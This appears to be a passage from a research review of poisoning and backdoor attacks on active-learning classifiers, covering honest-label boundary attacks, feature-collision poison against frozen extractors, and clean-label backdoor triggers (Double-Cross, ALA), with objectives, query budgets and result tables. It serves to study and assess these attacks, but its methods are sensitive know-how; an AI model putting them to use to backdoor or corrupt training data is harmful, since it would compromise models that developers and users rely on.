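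The dispute matters because a single wrong label in the right place can do lasting damage. Suppose the annotator in the threshold example wrongly labels 0.5 positive. The search interval becomes 0 to 0.5, which doesn't contain the true threshold of 0.6. Every later label is correctly negative, so the learner closes in on 0.5 and misclassifies everything from 0.5 to 0.6, however many labels it requests. The same wrong label among hundreds of correct ones would have little effect on the conventional learner that minimises its training mistakes.

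Heinzler identifies this as the main difficulty with noisy labels. A learner can treat each new label as reliable information about the true rule if labels are always correct, but if some are wrong, it needs a criterion for how much evidence justifies changing its estimate. It could wait for several nearby labels to agree before narrowing the interval, but it would then need more labels even without an attack.

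### An attack with honest labels

Miller and colleagues set out to show that an attacker could do damage without any mislabelling. Their attacker projects every sample in the pool and the labelled set onto the nearest point of the model's current decision boundary, which gives about 200 candidates with maximum uncertainty. The attacker then estimates how much labelling each candidate would improve the model, using the same expected-utility score that some active learners use to pick samples, and adds the candidate with the lowest estimate to the pool.

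Such a sample lies exactly on the boundary, so no clean sample can be closer, and the learner, which selects by uncertainty, chose it in every round. With one poison sample among 190 clean ones, this is an enrichment factor of 191, the highest possible.

The first test problem had two features. The samples formed two round, slightly overlapping clouds, drawn from normal distributions centred at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The best boundary between the clouds is the vertical axis, and the simulated annotator labelled each sample by which side of the axis it was on. A straight line therefore fits every label, and the learner was a linear SVM, so the poison shouldn't have been able to mislead it permanently.

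The results are consistent with this. In a single run, nine poison labels visibly tilted the boundary away from the vertical. Averaged over ten runs, the attack reduced accuracy for about the first 15 labels, and then the model recovered. Miller and colleagues concluded that the attack only delays the learner in reaching a good boundary. The recovery is striking because, apart from the ten samples it started with, the learner found a good boundary using only samples that the attacker had chosen for being unhelpful.

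The attack held back learning for much longer on the second test problem, which used images of the handwritten fives and sixes. Each image had 784 features, one for each pixel. The numbers of labelled and unlabelled samples were the same as before, and Miller and colleagues measured accuracy on 918 other digits. The learner again selected the poison in every round.

The annotator's rule can't explain the difference, because the stand-in for the annotator was an SVM that separated all the fives from all the sixes with a flat boundary, so a rule of the right type again fitted every label. The number of features is a more likely explanation. With one feature, the boundary is a single point, and an attacker who wants a sample on it has no choice about where to put it. With two, the boundary is a line, and the attacker can search along it for the place where a label helps the learner least. With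 784, the attacker has a far larger surface to search, and the boundary can be wrong in far more directions than a few honest labels can correct. In a related result, Blum and colleagues proved that the amount of clean data an SVM needs to resist chosen mistakes can grow exponentially with the number of features.

On the digits, uncertainty-based selection was the best strategy without the attack and the worst with it. Random selection held up well under attack but learned more slowly when there was none. This counts against the idea that selection protects the learner, since a developer who spent the same budget on randomly chosen samples would have left most of the poison unlabelled, while the active learner had all of it labelled. Miller and colleagues' remedy was to mix selection methods.

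### How much the attacker has to know

These results depend on a very well-informed attacker, although Miller and colleagues criticise the 2014 paper for assuming an even better-informed one. The attacker in that paper knows the true distribution of samples and labels, and anyone who knew that could write down the best possible classifier without training anything. In practice, even the developer can only estimate the distribution from limited data.

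Miller and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that the attacker knows the classifier only when security isn't a concern and the developer might use a public model, or when the attacker is an insider, such as an employee of the company that designed the classifier. Other attackers would have to rely on queries, which can expose them. Earlier work copied commercial classifiers with perhaps ten thousand queries or more, but these queries were random and looked nothing like normal inputs, so Miller and colleagues think a service could easily have detected them.

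Their attacker avoids these difficulties because it knows the exact boundary in every round. An outsider could only estimate the boundary, and if a malicious sample is slightly off the true one, a closer clean sample may be chosen for labelling instead. An outsider could therefore probably cause only a shorter delay than the one they measured, particularly on the digits, where there is much more to estimate.

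### Samples that people can't label

The digits experiment also does not show how a person would label the superimposed fives and sixes. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, describe a 1992 project in which Lang and Baum asked people to label images constructed by a learning algorithm. A typical image was a blur midway between a five and a seven, and people's answers were so inconsistent that the project failed. The images in the 2017 attack are much like these, but the SVM that labelled them was always consistent.

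If annotators guess, there may be no rule that fits all their labels, and the learner loses the protection that honest labels give it. The attacker could then cause lasting errors without controlling any labels, by planting samples that people tend to mislabel. Miller and colleagues expected that mislabelling would probably make the loss of accuracy persist.

An attacker can do less harm if annotators are allowed to answer "I don't know". Angluin and colleagues analysed learning when an adversary chooses which samples receive a wrong answer or no answer. They constructed a learning problem for which wrong answers increase the number of queries far more than missing answers do. They also argued that when a person can't classify an image, it doesn't matter how the finished model classifies it. A developer who lets annotators reject unclear samples can therefore prevent much of the error. But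 the annotator has to look at each sample before rejecting it, so the attacker can still waste the annotator's time.

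## Samples that look alike to the model but carry different labels

Correct labels protect a learner only if it could learn some rule that fits all of them. An attacker can break that condition even when the photographs are clear and the annotators are careful. Suppose a photograph of a bird and a photograph of a horse both look normal to a person, but the program converts them into the same list of numbers. The annotator correctly labels one "bird" and the other "horse". The model works only from the numbers, so it must give both photographs the same answer and will be wrong about at least one.

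Müller and Böttinger based an attack on this idea. It targets a learner that combines active learning with transfer learning, in which a developer reuses a network that someone else trained on a large dataset. This network, called the feature extractor, turns each sample into a vector of features. For images they used ResNet-50, a public image-recognition network that turns a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels into 2,048 features. The developer keeps the extractor's parameters frozen and trains only a small network on top of it, called the head, to turn features into labels. This suits projects with few labels, because ResNet-50 has more than 25 million parameters and a few hundred samples are not enough to retrain them safely.

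### The objective

For each original sample x, the attacker looks for a change δ that will

minimise ‖f(x + δ) − μ‖ + β‖δ‖.

Here f is the feature extractor, and μ is a fixed feature vector shared by all poison samples. The first term is the distance between the altered sample's features and μ. The second is the size of the alteration, weighted by β. If the total is small, the sample's features are close to μ, but to a person it still looks very like the original.

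*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes the earlier attack by Shafahi and colleagues, which has nearly the same form but moves poison from one class towards a single target image. Müller and Böttinger use no target image and instead move samples from all ten classes to the same point, so that the labels there contradict one another.

They chose the zero vector for μ and found it worked better than a vector of ones or the average feature values. The optimisation converged more easily. Clean samples almost never have all-zero features, so the learner is uncertain about that point from the start.

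### One property serves both aims

Suppose the annotator has labelled n samples at μ, and nₖ of them belong to class k. The head gives all of them the same probabilities, with pₖ for class k. Their contribution to the usual logarithmic loss is −Σ nₖ log pₖ, which is smallest when pₖ = nₖ/n, so the head does best at μ by matching the proportions of the labels. With equal numbers from ten classes, it gives each class a probability of 10%, and the entropy is log 10, or about 2.30, the highest possible for ten classes.

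The poison samples still in the pool share those features, so their scores stay near the maximum however many others the annotator has labelled. In the threshold example, planting copies was useless because labelling one determined the label of all the others. Here, the label of one poison sample doesn't help the model predict the label of the next. A first label of "bird" shifts the prediction at μ towards birds, but the next poison sample probably belongs to another class and shifts it back. This fits Müller and Böttinger's observation that the attack worked better when the poison was evenly spread over the classes.

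The same property prevents the head from learning anything useful from the poison. For example, a one-layer head computes its class scores as Wz + b, where z is the feature vector, W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of ten constants. If z is zero, the scores are just b. During training, a sample contributes a gradient of (p − y)zᵀ to W, where p is the list of predicted probabilities and y is the correct label written as a vector. This gradient is also zero when z is zero, so a sample exactly at the zero vector can change only the constants, and a balanced set of labels pushes those towards equality.

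In practice the collisions weren't exact, so the poison kept some influence on the weights. That influence was probably small, since the optimisation cut the objective by at least 98% on all three datasets.

A single optimisation therefore gets the samples selected and makes their labels useless. This counts against Müller and Böttinger's own reason for saying that active learners are harder to poison.

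*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) includes a related experiment in which the attacker tries to keep a conventional regression model from learning the correct value for one data point. The attacker overwrites some samples in each training batch with that point's features and gives each copy a random label. This also creates contradictory labels for identical features, but the attacker has to falsify them, whereas in the attack on the active learner an honest annotator supplies them.

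### What the attacker has to know

The attacker knows neither the head nor the acquisition function. They don't need to know the head because every head built on the same extractor receives the same colliding features. Zhi and colleagues' poison, by contrast, didn't transfer from one model to another.

The attacker has to know the extractor. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* points out that two samples that are close in one extractor's feature space may not be close in another's. Cinà and colleagues conclude that feature collision isn't practical without the extractor's exact details, although designing the poison against several extractors at once can help. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) warns, however, that an attacker could collect many of the standard public models and make samples that collide in all of them. Müller and Böttinger tested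 only the case in which the attacker had the right extractor.

Their assumption that the attacker doesn't know the acquisition function is less impressive than it sounds, because the attack is designed to create uncertainty and they tested it only on a learner that selects by entropy. Diversity-based selection would probably resist it much better. It might choose the first poison sample, since the zero vector is far from all the clean data, but it would have little reason to choose a second one with the same features. Zhi and colleagues also left diversity-based selection to future work.

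### The six experiments

Müller and Böttinger used three datasets with ten classes each: STL (photographs of 96 by 96 pixels), CIFAR-10 (smaller photographs), and recordings of spoken commands such as "yes" and "left" from Google's AudioSet. They used YAMNet, a public audio network, as the extractor for the recordings. They set aside a tenth of each dataset to make the poison from and another tenth to measure accuracy.

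For each dataset they made 500 poison samples, 50 per class. Each sample took one to two minutes on an ordinary processor without a graphics card, so a full set would take 10 to 16 hours. The learner started with 20 clean labelled samples, then requested 500 labels, always for the sample with the highest entropy. They ran this with a one-layer head and with a two-layer head.

The first four columns of results below come from their table. The enrichment factor and the number of clean samples follow from those figures.

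| Data | Layers in head | Accuracy without poison | Accuracy with poison | Poison chosen | Expected under random choice | Enrichment factor | Clean samples labelled, including the first 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL | 1 | 86.2% | 34.7% | 100% | 12.6% | 7.9 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 43.2% | 26.7% | 100% | 1.3% | 77 | 20 |
| AudioSet | 1 | 25.2% | 14.3% | 100% | 1.6% | 62 | 20 |
| STL | 2 | 84.4% | 70.0% | 86.0% | 12.6% | 6.8 | 90 |
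| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 42.8% | 34.1% | 83.2% | 1.3% | 64 | 104 |
| AudioSet | 2 | 26.3% | 14.1% | 99.8% | 1.6% | 62 | 21 |

The enrichment factor is the selection rate divided by the rate under random choice. The random rates are rounded, so the larger factors are approximate. Because the number of poison samples equals the number of labels, the two upper limits on enrichment, N/B and N/m, are the same. All three one-layer heads reached this limit, selecting every poison sample and using every label on poison. The factor for STL is low because its pool was small and poison was already common in it.

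These are very high selection rates for an attacker who didn't know the model's head. The damage varied much more. In the introduction, Müller and Böttinger say that the attack reduces accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, but this happened only for STL with one layer. The other five drops were between 9 and 17 points. (They give the poisoned accuracy for that one case as 34% in the abstract and 36% in the conclusion. The table has 34.7%.)

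The drop in percentage points understates the harm to the audio models, which weren't accurate to begin with. Guessing among ten equally common classes gets about 10% right, so the one-layer model's fall from 25.2% to 14.3% erased roughly 70% of its advantage over guessing. By the same measure, the STL models lost about two-thirds of their advantage with one layer and about a fifth with two.

The introduction also gives a selection rate of 94.8% "even when the poisoned samples are outnumbered 1:50". None of the six experiments had this result. The figure is almost certainly the average of the six selection rates, which is 94.8%. The 1:50 ratio also seems to be an average. The random rates imply about 7 clean samples per poison sample for STL, 76 for CIFAR-10 and 61 for AudioSet, with a mean of 48. The text gives the STL ratio as 1:8, but that is closer to the poison's share of the whole pool.

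The one-layer heads chose all the poison in the two large pools, where it was much rarer than one in 50, so the averages don't exaggerate the attack's ability to get selected. But 94.8% is an average over different ratios and both kinds of head. A reader could easily mistake it for a measurement at one ratio and miss the difference between the heads.

### Why accuracy fell

The poison could have lowered accuracy by training the head badly, or by using up labels that would otherwise have gone to clean samples. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. With one layer, the attacked learner finished with the same 20 clean samples it started with, about two per class if they were evenly spread. Its 34.7% accuracy on STL may be close to what it would have achieved with those 20 samples alone. Müller and Böttinger don't report the accuracy after the first 20 labels, which would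 have largely distinguished the two explanations.

The algebra for the zero vector supports the second explanation, and so do the results for two layers. On STL, the two-layer head selected 430 poison samples, which left 70 labels for clean ones, so it trained on 90 clean samples instead of 20 and reached 70% accuracy instead of 35%. On CIFAR-10 it also got more clean samples than the one-layer head and did better. On AudioSet it got only one more, and its accuracy was about the same. An apparently small difference in the selection rate can change accuracy a lot, because the first few dozen clean labels raise it so much.

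Two-layer heads may also handle contradictory labels better. Even at the zero vector, their output depends on first-layer constants and second-layer weights, so training can change it in more ways. This could explain why some clean samples outranked the poison, though nobody has tested that.

The distinction matters for the labelling cost. The experiments stop after 500 labels, which is when a learner that always selects poisoned samples runs out of them. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) describes this worst case in theory. An attacker who corrupts a share η of a dataset of m samples may be able to make the learner's first ηm queries all go to corrupted samples. That attacker can also change labels, but the one-layer heads also selected all the poisoned samples first when the labels had not been changed.

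After the first 500 labels, a one-layer head could have selected only clean samples. If the poison only displaces clean data, the learner might have reached its usual accuracy on STL after about 1,000 labels instead of 500. If the contradictory labels also interfere with training, it would have needed more, or might never have recovered fully. Müller and Böttinger measured the error at a fixed budget, not how many more labels the developer would need to regain the lost accuracy.

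Displacement would also mean that the same poison does much less harm to a conventional learner. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the poison was about 1.3% of the pool. A developer who labelled and trained on everything would have nearly 38,000 clean samples, and the 500 contradictory ones would sit at a point in feature space where clean images almost never fall. The head could get all 500 wrong without making many more mistakes on ordinary images. The poison is probably dangerous in this case because the active learner selects it for labelling.

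Conventional learners with frozen extractors are still vulnerable to poison designed for them. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a head on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images plus 1,500 poison images, which kept the labels of the originals. When they limited how far the poison images could differ from clean ones, the weaker methods reduced accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Their best method reduced it by about 22 points, or 33 with a looser limit. Without any limit, another method reduced it by 39 points, but its images were unrecognisable, so an annotator couldn't have labelled them honestly.

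The attacker in those experiments knows the training data, the model and the training procedure. It first works out bad parameters for the head and then designs poison that will lead training towards them. Müller and Böttinger's attacker needs only the extractor, because the learner excludes most of the clean data. The two sets of accuracy figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference in required knowledge suggests that active learning doesn't always make the attacker's job harder.

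### How far the results go

Active learning is meant for small labelled sets, so a budget of 500 labels isn't unrealistic. But using exactly 500 poison samples favours the attacker, because the poison can fill the whole budget. With 50 poison samples, 450 labels would have been left for clean data even if every poison sample had been selected. Müller and Böttinger didn't vary the amount of poison, so their results can't show how quickly the harm grows with it.

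Two of the three learners were also poor without an attack. The CIFAR-10 models reached only 43% accuracy, while Lu and colleagues got 93% on the same dataset with a different pretrained version of ResNet-50. Lu and colleagues also had 50,000 labels and enlarged the images before passing them to the extractor, so active learning does not explain the whole gap. The audio models reached about 26% at best. Only the two STL experiments show what the attack does to a model someone might want to use, and their results were very different.

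A program gave each altered sample the label of the original image or recording, on the assumption that a person would see or hear the same thing. Müller and Böttinger didn't ask anyone to label the samples or pick out the altered ones, but they published the audio recordings and show four pairs of STL images in which the changes are hard to notice. An annotator would have less trouble with these images than with the superimposed digits in the attack by Miller and colleagues.

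The attack also depends on the extractor staying frozen, since Müller and Böttinger found that training it together with the head removed the effect.

Only Müller, one of the original researchers, seems to have repeated the result, in another set of STL experiments reported in the doctoral dissertation *Integrity and Correctness of Machine Learning Data* (2022). With a one-layer head, the learner again selected all the poison, and accuracy fell from 85.2% to 39.4%. With a two-layer head, it selected 83.4% of the poison, and accuracy fell from 82.4% to 64.5%. The difference between the heads therefore appeared again, but some figures changed by about five points. The two-layer head did worse than in the first experiment despite having slightly more clean samples, so either the results vary a good deal from run to run or displacement isn't the whole explanation.

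Zhi and colleagues present their framework as the first to attack active learning through the acquisition function, and they neither cite nor repeat the collision attack. No one has yet independently confirmed the collision attack's results or tested it on the same data with a different extractor or acquisition function.

Müller's dissertation contains a useful check on the mechanism. Shifting every image by one to three pixels misaligns the attacker's alterations with the extractor's filters, so the poison samples no longer share the same features. The learner still selected between 40% and 52% of them, three to four times the random rate. With a one-layer head and a shift of one pixel, accuracy was 84.7% with the poison in the pool and 82.9% without it. Without the feature collision, the poison samples were slightly altered photographs with correct labels, and the learner could train on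 hundreds of them without harm.

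## Backdoors that must pass both the selection step and the annotator

In a clean-label backdoor, an attacker might add the same faint pattern, called the trigger, to several hundred photographs of frogs. An annotator correctly labels them all "frog". The model trained on them classifies ordinary images as well as before, but it may call a truck with the trigger a frog.

A backdoor attacker therefore needs neither false labels nor a drop in accuracy, which makes it easier to create samples that are both selected and harmful. In the attack by Miller and colleagues, the poison had to be nearly useless as training data, whereas a frog photograph with a trigger can be a good training example and still implant the backdoor.

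Honest labels can't rule out the correct rule, but this gives the developer little protection because they may not rule out a backdoored rule either. Suppose the correct rule classifies a photograph by its content, while the backdoored rule does the same except that it answers "frog" whenever the pattern is present. Every training photograph with the pattern really does show a frog, so both rules fit every honest label. They give different answers only for photographs of other things that carry the pattern. Clean data contain none of these, so the developer could buy thousands more clean labels without ruling out the backdoored rule. An honest label for a photograph of a truck with the pattern would rule it out, but once the backdoor works, the model classifies such a truck as a frog with high confidence, so an uncertainty-based learner is unlikely to select the photograph for labelling.

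Whether the model learns the backdoored rule depends on training. In the one-layer head from the collision attack, a sample changes the weights in proportion to p − y, the gap between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. If the model already gives a triggered frog a 99% probability of being a frog, the gap for that class is 0.01, and the model learns almost nothing from the photograph or its trigger. If it gives 40%, the gap is 0.6, sixty times as large. With honest labels, the model should therefore learn the trigger better from photographs it is unsure about, which uncertainty-based selection also favours. Deep networks are more complicated, but the model's uncertainty about a sample can make that sample both more likely to be selected and more harmful.

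The trigger is harder to get right. It has to be strong enough for the model to learn but faint enough for an annotator to overlook, and it mustn't make the model so confident about the photograph that the learner doesn't select it for labelling.

### The three conditions in Double-Cross

*Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021) sets three conditions for its poison images. The learner must select them, the annotators must give them the label the attacker wants, and retraining on them must change the model's behaviour.

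Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give the example of a classifier that screens out unacceptable advertisements. The attacker uploads harmless advertisements that carry a trigger, and annotators label them "acceptable". After retraining, the attacker adds the trigger to racist or extremist advertisements, which the classifier now lets through. The annotators miss the trigger but label the harmless advertisements correctly, although the paper describes this as misleading the annotators.

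The attack targets a model that is already trained and keeps learning from a stream of new images. An image is sent for labelling whenever the margin between the model's two highest class probabilities falls below a threshold. The attacker doesn't know the model's architecture or parameters but can submit unlabelled images and query the model. In the grey-box version, the attacker sees the probability of each class and knows the acquisition function. In the black-box version, the attacker sees only the predicted class.

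The attacker makes the trigger by training a separate network, called a generator, with a loss that has two penalties. The first applies when the trigger's strength is outside a permitted range, either strong enough to be noticed or so weak that the trigger has nearly vanished. The second applies when the strength is within that range but the model is too confident about an image that carries the trigger.

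The attacker puts the same trigger on many images of the target class, so that the model is repeatedly trained on the pattern together with the label. This takes the place of a loss term for the change in behaviour. The attacker therefore doesn't have to simulate the victim's retraining for each trial trigger, which is the part of the two-level problem that takes the most computation.

A black-box attacker can't measure the margin, so the penalty applies when the model classifies a triggered image correctly, because a mistake is a rough sign of low confidence. Mistakes are a less precise signal than the margin, but the attacker can use them without knowing the learner's acquisition function.

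A trigger optimised for one condition alone tends to fail another. Ordinary backdoor triggers, such as a small square in the corner of a picture, are easy for a model to learn, but the model may still classify a cat with a square in the corner so confidently that it never requests a label. Heavy noise makes the model uncertain enough to select the image, but a person can easily see it. When Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues made simple noise about as faint as their learned trigger, it succeeded about 60% of the time. Optimising only for faintness would remove the trigger altogether.

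Selection and annotation limit only the training images. Nobody labels the input when the attacker uses the backdoor, so the trigger can be stronger at that point. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues trained the model on a faint trigger and tested it on brighter versions, which raised the success rate. Their results are therefore for triggers more visible than the ones the annotators saw.

### How well the attack worked

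On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the backdoor succeeded more than 90% of the time in both the grey-box and black-box versions. Accuracy on normal images didn't fall. The triggered images made up less than 0.1% of the training data.

In one case, 778 triggered images passed selection and labelling. An average ImageNet class has about 1,280 images, so the poison was equal to roughly 60% of a typical class. It made up only about 0.06% of the training data, mainly because there are 999 other classes, and that percentage makes the attack look smaller than it was.

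For smaller images, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues report only the black-box version. It succeeded 68% of the time on average across the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and 48% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. With aeroplanes as the target class on CIFAR-10, it succeeded 85% of the time, so an attacker who can choose the target may do better than the average.

These results took 50 rounds of retraining, with an average of 28 triggered images per round on CIFAR-10 and 283 on SVHN, or about 1,400 and 14,000 images in total. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues found it harder to make good triggers for images this small. They tuned the attack on one CIFAR-10 class and reused those settings for every other class and for SVHN, so more tuning might have produced higher figures.

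Repeated access also helped on ImageNet, where two rounds of 256 triggered images gave a higher success rate than one round of 512. An attacker who can contribute data repeatedly can therefore keep each contribution small.

The main practical obstacle is that training a generator took up to about 520,000 queries to the victim model, far more than the roughly 10,000 that Miller and colleagues thought a service could easily detect. These queries were less conspicuous than random inputs, though, because they were ordinary photographs with faint noise. When Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues stopped training the generator early, the model could often still learn the resulting trigger, but the trigger was easier to see, so the later queries mostly served to hide it. Some generators produced a good trigger after far fewer queries, depending on their starting point.

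### A test with paid annotators

Most experiments on poisoned active learners replace the annotator with stored labels. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues instead used SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning platform, which sends selected images to paid workers. They attacked only their own model, and their institution's ethics board approved the study.

All the triggered images met SageMaker's default selection rule. This was an easier test than the ImageNet experiments because the default threshold was more lenient, and many clean images would also pass it.

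The workers then labelled 1,000 images, of which 210 carried triggers. Three workers saw each image and could choose one of five classes or "unsure". The triggered images received the intended label 98.1% of the time, compared with 99.1% for clean images. The workers marked the other four triggered images, all of crayfish, "unsure".

This is good evidence that people can still recognise what a photograph shows when it contains a faint trigger, but weaker evidence that they wouldn't notice the trigger. Nobody had told the workers to look for tampering, and they didn't need to look closely to tell a crayfish from a Rottweiler or a motorhome. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note that the pattern is visible when one zooms in. A radiologist labelling scans would presumably look harder than someone sorting animals and vehicles for a small fee.

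The researchers also didn't retrain the model on the workers' labels. They reused images that had already implanted a backdoor in their own experiments, and reasoned that retraining would have the same effect if SageMaker selected those images and the workers labelled them as intended. That seems reasonable, since the labels were nearly all the same.

SageMaker also trains on images it doesn't send to workers. If the model is confident about an image, the platform adds it to the next round of training with the model's own label. An attacker could try to make images that the model confidently mislabels, and no person would check them. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues mention this possibility but don't test it. Such an attack would resemble Carlini's attack on semi-supervised learning more than an attack on an active learner.

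### What selection adds

Measuring how much selection contributes requires comparing the same poison under different acquisition functions. Zhi and colleagues, who don't cite Double-Cross, did this in 2025 with an attack they call ALA.

Zhi and colleagues also attack a trained model that is adapting to new data. The pool consists of test images that they blurred or otherwise corrupted until the model misclassified them. The attacker knows the model's parameters and starts with the target-class images that have the highest entropy. In Double-Cross, the attacker designs the trigger to attract selection, whereas here the attacker uses existing triggers and alters the photograph underneath, repeatedly keeping whichever variation has the highest entropy once the trigger is added.

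They tested two triggers, here called the wave and the patch. The wave is a faint ripple across the whole picture. The patch is a small, barely visible mark, combined with slight changes to the rest of the picture. The table shows the results for the wave on CIFAR-10 with 0.5% poison, before and after the attacker optimised the images for selection. The learner labelled 10% of the pool, so the enrichment factor is the selection rate divided by 10%.

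| Acquisition function | Selection rate, before and after | Enrichment factor, before and after | Backdoor success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6%, 8.6% | 0.8, 0.9 | 14.6%, 16.4% |
| Entropy | 29.1%, 89.4% | 2.9, 8.9 | 29.7%, 43.7% |
| Margin | 14.6%, 35.5% | 1.5, 3.6 | 21.0%, 30.0% |
| Least confidence | 28.5%, 95.8% | 2.9, 9.6 | 27.1%, 48.2% |

Entropy selection helped the attacker. After optimisation, the backdoor succeeded 44% of the time when the learner selected images by entropy and 16% when it selected them at random. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the pool contained about 50 poison images, of which the learner picked about 45 by entropy and about 4 at random.

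Zhi and colleagues averaged the success rates over all ten possible target classes. A model that ignores the trigger would still average about 10%, because it assigns every image to one of the ten classes. Against that baseline, random selection implanted only a very weak backdoor.

Before optimisation, the attacker had already picked the most uncertain images of the target class, which alone gave an enrichment factor of about 3 under entropy. The results from before optimisation therefore aren't quite a neutral baseline either.

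Zhi and colleagues also ran a control in which they forced the learner to take all the poison in the first round. Success was 46%, only slightly more than entropy achieved by itself. Even perfect selection would have left the backdoor failing more than half the time, so the limit at that point was what the images could teach the model. A shorter optimisation led the learner to select 76% of the poison instead of 89%, and success was virtually the same. (Zhi and colleagues call the control an upper bound, but least confidence exceeded it by two points, so differences of that size probably don't mean much.)

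### High selection with little or no backdoor

The next table shows the results for all three datasets with 1% poison, selection by entropy and fully optimised images. The last column is the control with forced selection. Fashion-MNIST is the set of clothing pictures mentioned earlier.

| Data and trigger | Selection rate | Enrichment factor | Backdoor success | Success under random selection | Success with forced selection |
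|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wave | 73.6% | 7.4 | 48.1% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, wave | 79.7% | 8.0 | 34.2% | 21.6% | 31.5% |
| SVHN, wave | 86.2% | 8.6 | 94.0% | 84.4% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 74.0% | 7.4 | 33.8% | 11.5% | 66.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, patch | 61.8% | 6.2 | 22.4% | 13.3% | 47.6% |
| SVHN, patch | 67.3% | 6.7 | 10.1% | 10.1% | 10.1% |

The enrichment factors are fairly similar, between 6 and 9, but the success rates range from 10% to 94%. A high enrichment factor means that the poison reached the training set, but it is very weak evidence that the model learned the trigger.

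On SVHN, the learner selected two-thirds of the patch poison, but the attack's success rate stayed at 10%, as expected from a model that ignores the trigger. Forcing the learner to include the remaining poison made no difference. The wave trigger reached 84% even with random selection, which picked only about a tenth of the poison. The learner's selection raised that by only about ten points, to 94%, the attack's highest success rate.

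Zhi and colleagues conclude that the patch is ineffective against active learning, citing a graph in which its success rate stays near 10% even with forced selection. They describe the graph as showing CIFAR-10, but it is captioned SVHN, and their detailed results show that the caption is right. On CIFAR-10, forced selection gave the patch a success rate of 67%, higher than the wave's 60%. The patch failed completely only on SVHN. They used a different type of network for each dataset, so the cause could be the network or the data.

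The CIFAR-10 result for the patch is also odd because more poison did less damage. When Zhi and colleagues used half as much poison and forced all 50 or so images into training, the success rate was 55%. In the run in the table, the learner selected about 74 poison images, but the success rate was only 34%. The learner selected nearly all of them in the first round, so they entered training hardly any later than the forced images.

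The optimisation added noise and blur and changed the brightness, which might have made the patch harder to learn. The control has one success rate across all levels of optimisation, so it probably used only one version of the images, most likely the unoptimised one. If so, the attacker made the images easier to select but less harmful, much as Ren and colleagues found with language-model data. The wave trigger lost much less of its effectiveness, so this conflict seems to depend on the trigger.

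### Side effects that a developer might notice

Even when the triggers are faint and the model's accuracy is normal, the attack by Zhi and colleagues leaves a visible sign, because all the poison belongs to one class. With the wave trigger on CIFAR-10 and 1% poison, the learner selected 73% of the poison in the first round. The first batch was the same size as the poison set, so poison also made up about 73% of the batch. On SVHN the share was 86%. If the target class in CIFAR-10 were frogs, the annotator would label at least 73 of every 100 pictures "frog", although only one in ten pictures in the dataset shows a frog.

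The poisoned batch would be very unevenly spread over the classes, and the more reliably the poison is selected, the greater the imbalance. This isn't proof of an attack, because uncertain images aren't always spread evenly either. To reduce the imbalance, an attacker could use less poison or spread it over several rounds. Double-Cross benefits from spreading, but the poison in ALA targets a particular version of the model and would have to be optimised again after each retraining.

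With the wave and 0.5% poison on CIFAR-10, the learner that selected by entropy reached 55.2% accuracy on clean images from the pool, while the one that selected at random reached 57.8%. On SVHN both reached 62.1%, and entropy helped only on Fashion-MNIST, by two points. In these tests, a developer who selected by entropy would have gained little or no accuracy while making the backdoor more likely to work. Entropy may have helped so little because the pool was unusual, in that the model starts out wrong about every clean image in it. In a project where active selection saves many labels, the developer would have more reason to accept the risk.

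### Adding the trigger before or after selection

Mendez compared poisoning before and after selection, using poison that wasn't designed to attract selection. With a trigger that slightly warps the image, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 51% when 1% of the pool was poisoned and 89% when 1% of the selected images were poisoned instead. With 5% poison, the rates were 75% and 98%. On traffic signs with 1% poison, they were 63% and 87%.

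Mendez doesn't report how much of the poison the learner selected, but the accuracy results don't fit the idea that selection diluted the poison (an enrichment factor below 1). On traffic signs, accuracy on clean images fell by 16 to 32 percentage points when the poison was in the pool before selection, and by 9 to 14 points when Mendez added it afterwards. If selection had diluted the poison, the first drop should have been smaller than the second.

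Mendez's claim that the attacks did not drastically affect clean accuracy is fair for handwritten digits, but the traffic-sign classifier lost 16 points or more, which a developer would surely notice. Mendez appears to have given the poison false labels in this comparison, which could explain part of the loss. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the selection step than about getting past an honest annotator.

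In another experiment with false labels, Mendez tested which of the selected images carried a trigger best. Images with the most certain predictions worked best, and those with the least certain worked worst. In one case on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate was about 90% with the most certain images and below 10% with the least certain.

This result depends on false labels, so it may not count against an attacker who relies on uncertainty to get selected and whose samples are then labelled honestly. If a model confidently classifies a picture as a dog but the picture is labelled "cat", nothing in the picture itself supports that label, so training pushes the model strongly towards using the trigger. With an honest label, a picture that the model already recognises produces almost no such push. The same p − y term therefore favours images the model is confident about when labels are false,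 and images it is uncertain about when labels are honest. (Mendez offers a different explanation, that the model learns and retains confident samples more firmly.) The formula doesn't explain why the difference was so large, and nobody has run the matching comparison with honest labels.

With honest labels, success depended on how many target-class images the learner selected. The warping trigger reached 92% success on CIFAR-10 but 44% on traffic signs, using the same simple network and up to 5% poison in each round. The learner requested 1,500 labels per round, an average of 150 for each of CIFAR-10's ten classes but only 35 for each of the 43 types of sign, fewer than the 75 poisoned images that the 5% limit would allow. In some runs on handwritten digits, the learner also selected fewer target-class images as training went on, presumably because the model had become sure of that class.

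### Access to the model

Results for the two attacks that optimise for selection seem to conflict on how much the attacker has to know. The black-box version of Double-Cross reached over 90% on ImageNet without access to the model's parameters. Zhi and colleagues report, without giving figures, that their poison didn't transfer between models and that backdoor success fell to about the random level along with the selection rate.

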